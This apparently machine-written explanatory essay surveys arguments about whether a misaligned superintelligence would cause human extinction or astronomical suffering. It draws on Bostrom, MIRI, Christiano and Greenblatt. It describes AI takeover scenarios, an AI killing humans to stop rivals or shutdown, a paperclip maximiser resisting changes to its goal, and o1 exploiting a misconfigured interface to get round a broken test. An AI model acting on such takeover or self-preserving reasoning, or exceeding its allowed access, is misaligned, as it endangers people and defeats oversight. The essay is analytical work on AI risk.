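# Extinction Risk, Suffering Risk and the Role of Humans in an AI's Goals

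## Extinction, suffering and the roles humans can play in an AI's goal

Researchers use the terms existential risk and suffering risk for the worst outcomes advanced artificial intelligence could bring about. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Both categories include risks that don't come from AI. A nuclear war or an engineered virus, for example, could be an existential risk. When AI is the cause, the usual worry is that a misaligned AI, one whose objective departs seriously from what its developers intended, becomes powerful enough to shape the future without human consent.

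According to one common view, whether an AI causes human extinction or human suffering depends on whether its objective has any use for humans. An AI with no use for humans destroys them as a side effect of pursuing its objective, while an AI that has a use for them keeps them alive and they suffer. This usefulness claim relies on several terms that people use loosely, so this section defines them first.

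### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a danger would affect one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly it would affect each of them. A danger is endurable if its victims can recover or find some way to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. These two scales form a grid of six cells, and Bostrom adds probability as a further dimension. A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

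An outcome can count as terminal even if nobody dies. Bostrom's list includes permanent enslavement, and he calls one class of existential risks "crunches", in which human life goes on but humanity can never develop further. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce a later and finer version of the grid. Its widest scope covers almost all future generations, and its worst severity includes both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. Their existential risks include an AI that permanently disempowers humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Extinction is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe, although many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

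Researchers also disagree somewhat about whose potential is at stake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk (2024)* refers only to "humanity" for practical reasons, but notes that Bostrom's 2013 wording includes all sentient beings. The choice matters more for AI than for asteroids, because an AI that killed everyone would arguably itself be intelligent life from Earth. Under Bostrom's wording, whether this was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether the future the AI built was a poor one. If only humanity's potential counts, killing everyone would be an existential catastrophe whatever the AI built afterwards.

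### Suffering risk

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk in 2013. They object that Bostrom's definition groups extinction with futures full of suffering, though many value systems would consider extinction much better than such futures. They define s-risks as events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", with significance measured relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could influence. In a talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel defines them more simply as severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

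These definitions set different thresholds. A catastrophe that caused a thousand times more suffering than all of Earth's history would meet Daniel's definition, but it might not meet Althaus and Gloor's if the future already seemed likely to contain far more avoidable suffering than that. Daniel's definition is easier to apply, and most later definitions resemble it.

Either way, the threshold for an s-risk is very high. In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come true, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. There are roughly eight billion people. If an AI kept all of them in misery, that would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's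 sense but, on numbers alone, not an s-risk. To cause an s-risk, the AI would have to extend those lives enormously or create new beings that suffer. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025) treats the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor, because with a fixed population the total suffering stays relatively limited even if the lives are horrible and very long. An argument that humans would survive and suffer therefore does not automatically establish an s-risk, or vice versa.

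### How the two categories overlap

Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks by extending the two scales of Bostrom's grid, scope and severity. He extended scope from dangers to all future human generations to dangers to all sentient life in the universe. He extended severity from outcomes that remove everything valuable to outcomes that also add a great deal of what everyone would want to avoid. To illustrate this on a small scale, he compared a fatal car crash with a lifetime of torture with no chance of escape, which is arguably worse. He called s-risks the worst existential risks because they rank highest on both scales. He added that this ranking does not address how likely s-risks are or whether anyone can do much about them.

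A qualification added to the published talk in June 2019 describes a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Someone who believes that the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. On that view, no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though the suffering is astronomical. Althaus and Gloor give a more lopsided example, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an x-risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if the unhappy beings had been happy too.

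Knutsson reports that writers on s-risk generally count such mixed futures as s-risks, provided the severe suffering in them is vast. If so, Daniel's claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks holds only for people who deny that a future with that much suffering could be humanity's full potential. That is a moral judgement about whether happiness can make up for suffering, and a definition can't settle it. Grey and Segerie still describe s-risks as a special class of existential risk, which is acceptable as a rough guide to most of the scenarios people discuss.

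With AI the categories come apart in several directions:

- An AI might kill everyone and then run factories and computers in which digital minds suffer, if minds that run on computers can suffer at all. Humans are extinct and the s-risk has come true as well.
- It might kill everyone and build nothing that feels anything.
- It might take control and leave people alive and fairly comfortable, with no say over their future. That is an existential catastrophe with neither extinction nor great suffering.
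- Humans might keep control of their AI, flourish, and spread a galactic version of factory farming.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe* discusses a further category, i-risk, for futures in which people survive but lose their sense of purpose (*ikigai* in Japanese).

### How suffering on that scale could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism into incidental, agential and natural. Incidental s-risks arise when the efficient way for an agent to reach its goal causes a great deal of suffering as a by-product, and the agent is either indifferent to this or unwilling to use a less efficient method to avoid it. Factory farming has the same structure on a smaller scale, since miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products. Baumann's possible future examples include learning systems that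 learn faster from negative signals and may be able to feel them. An advanced AI might also simulate sentient minds to study human psychology or predict what other agents will do, and people might run similar simulations for entertainment.

Agential s-risks involve an intention to harm. The motive may be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge for a real or imagined wrong. One side in an escalating war might also threaten to cause the worst outcome it can in order to make the other side yield. Natural s-risks can occur without a powerful agent. An example would be wild animal suffering, if it were common on many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth. If a human civilisation carried wildlife to other planets, he would classify the resulting suffering as incidental.

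He presents all of this as informed guesswork and suspects that the known scenarios may be only a small fraction of the total. Humans can be the victims in any of his categories, but he doesn't treat them as a special case, and most of his examples concern animals and artificial minds.

### Ends, means and paperclips

The usefulness claim depends on a different distinction, between ends and means. Something has terminal value to an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which uses "final" instead of "terminal", illustrates the difference with survival. Humans often seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might not value its survival this way, but in a wide range of situations it would still act to stay in existence, because it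 could then do more to achieve its goal.

An AI that values humans only as a means to its goal has reason to treat them well only while doing so serves that goal better than the alternatives. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, in a situation where promoting human welfare helps it do so. It would stop treating humans well as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying the human species.

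This distinction differs from Baumann's. Someone who tortures prisoners to force an enemy's surrender intends the harm, so the case is agential, but the harm is only a means. DiGiovanni similarly observes that an AI could be willing to cause an s-risk because suffering serves its goals, even if suffering is not itself the goal.

The standard example of a terminal goal unrelated to humans is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly gave it the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. A year earlier, Bostrom had described a similar case, in which a machine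 asked to solve a mathematical problem converts the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. A paperclip maximiser values everything else only as a means to making paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online community that discusses AI and rationality, adds that the machine improves even its own intelligence only because a smarter machine makes more paperclips.

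Paperclips are an arbitrary example of an AI's goal. Daniel describes the paperclip scenario as one of a broad class in which people inadvertently build a powerful agent whose goal is neither aligned with their values nor actively evil. The class is broad because of what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The goal could equally be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, and in 2012 Bostrom thought a simple goal like that would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values. The paperclip scenario has also become a point of comparison for other outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about AI risk, uses "hyperexistential risk" for AI outcomes even worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling up with paperclips.

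### The usefulness claim

A November 2025 essay on the novel *The Policy*, which concerns an AI named SIGMA, suggests that the difference between x-risk and s-risk often comes down to one question: "Are humans useful to the AI's objective?" An AI that maximises paperclips has no use for people except as atoms, so it converts them. An AI that maximises human productivity needs people to generate the productivity figures, so it keeps them functioning and optimises them in ways that make them suffer.

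The author groups turning matter into computing hardware, expanding across the galaxy, performing mathematical computations and harvesting solar energy with making paperclips, as goals that lead to extinction. The goals said to lead to s-risk are raising human productivity, speeding up human learning, generating human engagement, satisfying human preferences that the AI has learned wrongly, and maximising human happiness through a bad proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people really want). The author concludes that an AI whose training has half succeeded is more likely to lead to s-risk than to extinction, because partial success puts humans into its objective.

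The essay briefly describes s-risk as people surviving and wishing they had not. This is looser than the definitions above because, as the comparison with farming showed, such an outcome may fall well short of an astronomical scale. The essay also describes an AI that tests its plans on 10²⁰ digital minds and deletes them afterwards. That AI wouldn't need to have any use for living humans.

The word "useful" is harder to interpret. The paperclip maximiser can use humans as a supply of atoms, so the claim must be about uses that require people to stay alive. Even then, it covers two quite different situations, one where humans are workers and one where they generate metrics. The author treats these as the same when writing that the productivity maximiser cares about humans instrumentally, "as workers/metrics-generators".

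A worker is a means. Suppose an AI wants as much steel as possible and people are, for now, the cheapest labour. They matter to it until a robot can do the job for less. Suppose instead that the AI wants the highest possible output per human worker. No robot can stand in for the human here, because without human workers there is no figure to maximise. People have become part of what the objective measures, and improvements in robotics do not remove the AI's reason to have some of them about. (How many, and whether they would have to be real people, is another matter.)

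The essay's scenarios fall on both sides of this distinction. In one, SIGMA maximises gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces, by resorting to forced labour, altering people's biochemistry and arranging 23-hour working days. People are a means to output here, so the scenario works only if no machine could produce the same output more cheaply. In another, SIGMA maximises average scores on happiness surveys. It stimulates the brain's pleasure centres, edits memories, trains people to answer ten out of ten, or surveys only those who already report being happy. In this scenario people matter because the objective counts their answers, not because they do any work for SIGMA. That gives them little protection, since an AI with this goal gives weight only to a person's score, and no weight at all to anyone it leaves out of the survey.

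Asking whether an AI has a use for humans leaves out some possibilities. An AI might give people's welfare a little terminal weight among many other goals. Bostrom noted in 2003, while discussing how a friendly superintelligence should share out its benefits, that if those benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life. The same reasoning would apply to an AI with only a slight concern for humans, if it acted on that concern. An AI might also aim to hurt people, as the agents in Baumann's agential cases do. And an AI with no use for humans may still not be indifferent to them, because they can get in its way. As Bostrom wrote in a 2012 footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

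Humans can play several of these roles for a single AI at once, and the roles can change over time. An AI that relies on people to keep the power stations running may also regard them as an obstacle, since they could switch it off. Once it has machines to run the power stations, it no longer needs people for that, but they may still be an obstacle. The table lists the roles by how humans enter the AI's goal, though what would happen to them in each role is disputed.

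| Role of humans | How they enter the AI's goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material or obstacle | The goal does not concern humans, but their atoms, land or energy would serve it, or they might interfere with it | Bostrom's paperclip maximiser |
| Means | Living humans do something that helps the AI reach its goal, and a good enough substitute would do just as well | The AI in the essay on *The Policy* that uses forced labour to raise gross domestic product |
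| Part of what the objective measures | The quantity that the AI maximises is a fact about humans | The AI in the same essay that maximises average scores on happiness surveys |
| Object of slight concern | Human welfare has a small terminal weight beside other, larger goals | An AI that sets aside a tiny share of its resources for people and spends the rest on something else |
| Target of harm | The AI intends to hurt humans, for its own sake or to put pressure on someone | An AI that takes revenge for a perceived wrong, one of the motives on Baumann's list |

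## The case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with no concern for people would kill them all. One might expect it to leave them alone instead, since nearly all the energy and matter in the universe lies beyond Earth. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) is a short post that collects the basic arguments. MIRI's *The Problem* followed in 2025, as did the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a long online supplement of replies to objections.

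The AI in this argument gives no weight to humans or any other sentient life, and it could achieve its goals better with more resources, as a paperclip maximiser could. The steps below also assume that nobody can stop it. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of work every week. Experiments would slow these scientists down, but MIRI still expects them to beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power and that other capable AIs might resist a takeover.

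### Energy, matter and sunlight

Living things store energy, so an AI could burn them for fuel. Soares roughly estimates, recalling an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. Human bodies hold a small part of this energy. Soares also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

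Ten days of sunlight is not much energy, and a common reply is that a superintelligence would mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that the AI could do both. It would have reason to harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yields more energy than it takes, even if richer sources exist elsewhere. He adds that a small boost early on could bring enormous gains, because an AI that launched its probes slightly sooner would reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

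The AI could also kill everyone without touching their bodies. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates how much sunlight the AI would give up by leaving a gap for Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in two billion. He compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend even that much on something he has no interest in.

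If burning the whole biosphere yields about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, the Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere could therefore matter as fuel only until the AI had captured much of the Sun's output. After that, the threat to humans would be the loss of their sunlight.

Yudkowsky's comparison is an argument against the claim that people are safe because the solar system is large. He points out that an AI that cared about humans could save them even in a far smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive, and Earth already receives much more than that from the Sun. People's survival therefore depends on whether the AI has any reason to spare them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied under Soares's post that, because sparing them would take so little energy,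 even a very weak reason might be enough.

Industry on Earth could destroy the human habitat well before anyone built a Dyson sphere. MIRI imagines an AI that thinks at superhuman speed and builds machines that build more machines, so its industry grows exponentially. Waste products and heat from its engineering projects could make the planet uninhabitable "within a few months". This could happen if the AI were simply unwilling to slow down for humans' sake, even if it didn't target them or regard them as a threat. The estimate depends heavily on how fast self-copying machinery could spread, but slower growth would postpone the result without giving the AI a reason to prevent it.

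### Rivals and trading partners

Humans could also get in the AI's way. Soares grants that humanity alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but people who have just built one could build another, and the second might have different goals and be strong enough to compete. The first AI could try to prevent this by watching everyone, or by building infrastructure that could withstand any later AI. Soares thinks killing people would be easier, especially since they would try to evade surveillance. Even an AI that needed very little energy would have this reason to kill people if it wanted to protect its goal from interference. The argument depends on killing people being safer, or taking fewer resources, than guarding against them.

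Others hope that humans would survive by trading with the AI. They appeal to the law of comparative advantage, associated with the economist David Ricardo, under which a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
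| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods. But this comparison covers only cases in which Sylvania and its workers go on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If Freedonia were purely selfish and able to seize Sylvania's land, it would do so whenever it had a use for the land worth more than that hour. MIRI says more generally that the law stops holding when one side would gain more by overpowering the other than by trading with it.

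Trade would keep humans safe only if they could use their land, sunlight and atoms to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce from the same resources. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. Soares expects a capable enough AI to take a person apart once it can rearrange the atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without pay. Both compare humans to horses after the arrival of the car.

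Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same of any other use for people. In the book's supplement, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that an AI would find humans useful to keep only if they were "the best way for it to achieve some preference". *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. People are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could turn their atoms into objects more symmetrical than a person, or into factories that make wheels faster. Elon Musk's company xAI plans to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it will value humans as a source of both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans wouldn't come close to being the best way to increase any measure of truth the AI used.

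### An AI that stops at enough

All of this assumes an AI that keeps wanting more resources. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts might take them and stop. Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that companies have a commercial reason to replace an AI that wants so little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that can cure cancer or do new science, and he thinks training an AI on ever harder problems makes it more tenacious.

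Yudkowsky's example is o1, OpenAI's 2024 model. In one security test, o1 had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured interface that gave it control of the test machinery, and launched a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence for his larger claim, because a system can pursue a task relentlessly and still have no use for the Sun once the task is done.

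He also gives two more technical reasons, though he warns readers not to rest the case on them. An AI content with "good enough" might still build a successor that never stops working, because that is one way to get good enough results. And if training leaves an AI with a jumble of a hundred preferences, a single open-ended one is enough for the AI always to gain a little from more energy. It could then enclose the Sun to collect that energy, even if its other 99 preferences were easily satisfied.

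### From "if" to "will"

The argument so far is only that everyone dies if a superintelligence is wholly indifferent to humans and can use more resources. Soares says this is all his post argues. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that the point "is not enough to carry the argument that we'll likely all die", which also requires that the AI probably won't care about people at all. The post refers readers elsewhere for his reasons for believing that.

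MIRI defends the further premise at length. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes led people to eat well until they learned to make junk food. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, try out clever tests and make changes.

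Soares considers making an AI care even slightly about humans "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement, argues that the difficulty lies more in what the AI cares about than in how much. Having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so would repeat the same "best" day forever.

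They then suppose that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy spiteful and vengeful wishes as well as kind ones, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber the rest. The AI's other preferences would probably distort this one too, much as a human conservationist might want to edit agonising parasites out of nature. The examples are meant to show how many wrong versions there are, not to predict what an AI would do.

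The list is a strong argument that slight care wouldn't reliably lead to a good future, but a weaker argument that everyone would die, since several of its futures include living people, some of them miserable. An AI that doesn't care in the right way might still care in a wrong way that keeps people alive, and to conclude that everyone would die, one must also rule that out. Soares told commenters that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, though he doesn't count an improved imitation of humans as survival. He also doesn't claim to be confident that humanity would be denied even a small future, such as life in an alien zoo. He says he hasn't thought much about such cases because they matter little to him compared with the loss of nearly everything humanity could have achieved.

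### Killing without indifference

Indifference is also not the only way that AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort such events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. An omnicide, in their usage, kills all or almost all humans. Their five categories cover every possible case, and they illustrate each with a story:

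- **Nobody intends it.** Robots gain legal rights and take over most work and then politics. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining humans starve.
- **States.** Countries build fleets of drones that retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each attack triggers a larger one, and the machines go on fighting as people die.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has.
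- **Individuals.** People who want humanity dead rehearse the killing in simulated worlds until their plan works, then carry it out.
- **AI.** AI systems seize power and keep the surviving humans entertained until machines can run the whole economy. They then harvest the biosphere, humans included, for building materials and fuel.

In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, the AI's own objective is not the main problem. The drones retaliate as their owners instructed, and the killers' AI assistants help as asked. Solving the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not by itself prevent these deaths, so people's survival can't depend only on whether they are useful for an AI's objective.

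The last story ends with the outcome Soares predicts, but Critch and Tsimerman classify it as intentional. The two descriptions are compatible, because an AI can deliberately kill people for fuel while being indifferent to whether they live or die. Critch and Tsimerman don't assign probabilities to the stories, which they offer as answers to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone.

### What the view implies for suffering

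If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most people would die within months or years of the AI's victory, and their deaths might be painful. In the book's fictional takeover, as Kraus describes it, an AI called Sable starts a horrific plague that lasts for years, and later covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. But the suffering would end once everyone was dead, so its scale would fall far short of an s-risk.

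Humans also wouldn't stay useful long enough to suffer for generations. The supplement's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* says that humans would survive only if they stayed useful or the AI cared about them, and that "we can't stay useful" because better technology always brings better substitutes. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI prizes some peculiar symmetry that only humans have. They say it would clone or breed the most symmetrical people and store them using as few resources as possible, in conditions like those of factory-farmed hens, but that even this wouldn't last forever. They therefore accept much of the usefulness claim, since they agree that an AI with a use for humans would have no reason to treat them well, but they don't expect it to keep needing humans.

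In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. Until AI is self-sufficient, it would have to keep at least some people alive, though they wouldn't necessarily be miserable. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the humans who are still needed lead pleasant lives because contented people cause less trouble.

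An AI that maximises people's scores on happiness surveys would need people even if it were self-sufficient, but MIRI sets such cases aside because it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even a bad one. If this is right, an AI is unlikely to maximise survey scores because someone told it to, but it could still arrive at a similar goal by accident. MIRI itself expects training to give AIs goals that are unpredictable proxies for whatever developers were rewarding, and much of what they reward is human approval.

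## The case that humans would be kept alive because it costs so little

Some researchers agree that an AI with no reason to spare humans would probably kill them, but expect many people to survive an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. They argue that the AIs would give up so little by sparing humans that a very weak motive would be enough. Paul Christiano made this argument in his 2023 reply to Soares, and Carl Shulman supported it in the same discussion. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research added numerical estimates to the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

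If they are right, the usefulness claim is wrong about AIs that have no use for humans. Such an AI might keep people alive anyway, as a farmer might mow around a skylark nest he has no use for.

### What it would cost

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources by killing everyone. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible. Delay would matter more, because an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow its industrial growth a little. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

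The delay matters because it would put some galaxies out of reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay would lose about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of everything within reach. At that rate, a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. The loss would be greater if alien civilisations were claiming territory in the meantime, but Matolcsi argues that even then a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million.

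How much the AI would give up also depends on how much it preserves. Greenblatt's least demanding option is to scan people's brains and run them as software, which might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people physically alive takes more. The AI could let its industry grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then finish the expansion even if the oceans boiled. Leaving Earth intact takes the most, since the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, but Greenblatt still puts this below a billionth of its resources. Supporting people afterwards would add little, since he thinks a patient AI could let humans have a whole star and lose far less than it had already lost by delaying its expansion.

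Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Soares had also argued that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. Shulman replied that it could instead assign several superintelligent guards to every person, which wouldn't take much energy even compared with what a human body uses. Christiano agreed about very powerful AIs, but thought a weaker one might find it hard to be sure that humans were harmless without killing them.

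### Care left over from training

The simplest motive for keeping humans alive would be a little kindness, by which Christiano means caring whether the weak beings one happens to meet get what they want. He gives the example of cows, which people kill when it helps them achieve something, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks humanity would collectively give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting what weak creatures want. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. To be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth, one would have to be confident that it was a million times less kind than humans.

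One example is a weak basis for a generalisation, and Christiano considers several reasons to discount it. One is that humans may ask whether AI will be kind only because they happen to be kind themselves, just as a species that loved art might ask whether its machines would love art. He answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, so the question doesn't depend on humans being kind.

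Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano describes it, is that humans became kind through a long list of accidents. They needed to trade favours, were usually allied with the people around them, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks the length of the list makes kindness in other minds more likely. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have different accidents that make them kinder. For example, an AI learns to imitate people who are often kind, and kindness to humans helps it do well in training.

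Christiano did find one argument compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever enough to work out when kindness doesn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. Training could then remove the AI's kindness, but only if kindness made it do worse in training. He concluded that such arguments might lower the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero.

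Soares accepted part of this argument. He thought people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak beings what they want, in precisely the right way. But he considered the right way a narrow target, and expected that an AI that cared about humanity at all would prefer an optimised imitation of it to the real thing.

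It is also unclear what an AI with "slight care" for humans would do for them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. An AI that slightly valued a preserved Earth would likewise give it up if the same resources could make something it valued more, and the resources of even one galaxy could make a great deal.

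Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. By care he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources for someone, however much that share would buy. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI wouldn't care in this way if it judged outcomes purely by how matter ended up arranged, since it would treat existing humans only as part of the starting arrangement.

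An AI might therefore not spare humans even if doing so took only a small fraction of its resources. A few galaxies are a tiny share of the universe, but they could be made into an enormous number of paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser would value them by that number.

### Payment from aliens and simulators

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how his case for slight care divided between the AI's own kindness and trade, he guessed 40% kindness and 60% trade. He has in mind trade with parties other than the humans themselves, who would have little to offer a superintelligence.

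The easiest buyers to imagine are aliens, whom an AI might meet as it spread across space. They might value humans enough to pay for them with something the AI wants, so an AI that foresaw this could keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell. Soares finds the sale of scans plausible but thinks most people would call it death, and he asks what happens to someone if the AI sells several copies or the buyers distort the mind before restoring it. The aliens would also have to want humans in particular. One reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that aliens who only wanted happy beings to exist could make up for the loss of humanity by creating a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

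Another possible buyer is whoever might be simulating the world. Rolf Nelson suggested this on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it briefly as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi sets out a version in which the simulators are humans who fared better:

1. A human civilisation succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, and spreads through space.
2. It spends a small part of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
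3. When an AI takes over inside a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves the humans free and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, they give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise it gets at most a server to run on.
4. An AI that takes over a real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is simulated.

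The AI would have reason to spare humans even if it thought a simulation unlikely. Suppose it values every planet equally and gives probability *p* to being in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it expects to gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p*, so it expects a net gain whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If sparing humans would actually delay the AI rather than lose it a planet, the simulators would have to offer much more. Matolcsi thinks enough people would gladly contribute, since even a ten-millionth of humanity's eventual resources would be enough.

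Agents that can never meet or exchange messages might still make a similar bargain, which proponents call acausal trade. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips works out that a distant civilisation will make some if, and only if, the civilisation predicts that the AI will spare humans. Sparing humans then leads to more paperclips, although the AI will never see them. The civilisation might itself be human. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly branches, and people in a branch where AI went well might want to rescue people in a branch where it didn't.

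Christiano and Greenblatt also mention evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. An AI might reason that many agents elsewhere think much as it does, so if it does a little for what they value, they are probably doing a little for what it values, even though none of them can influence the others. Soares said ECL had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely.

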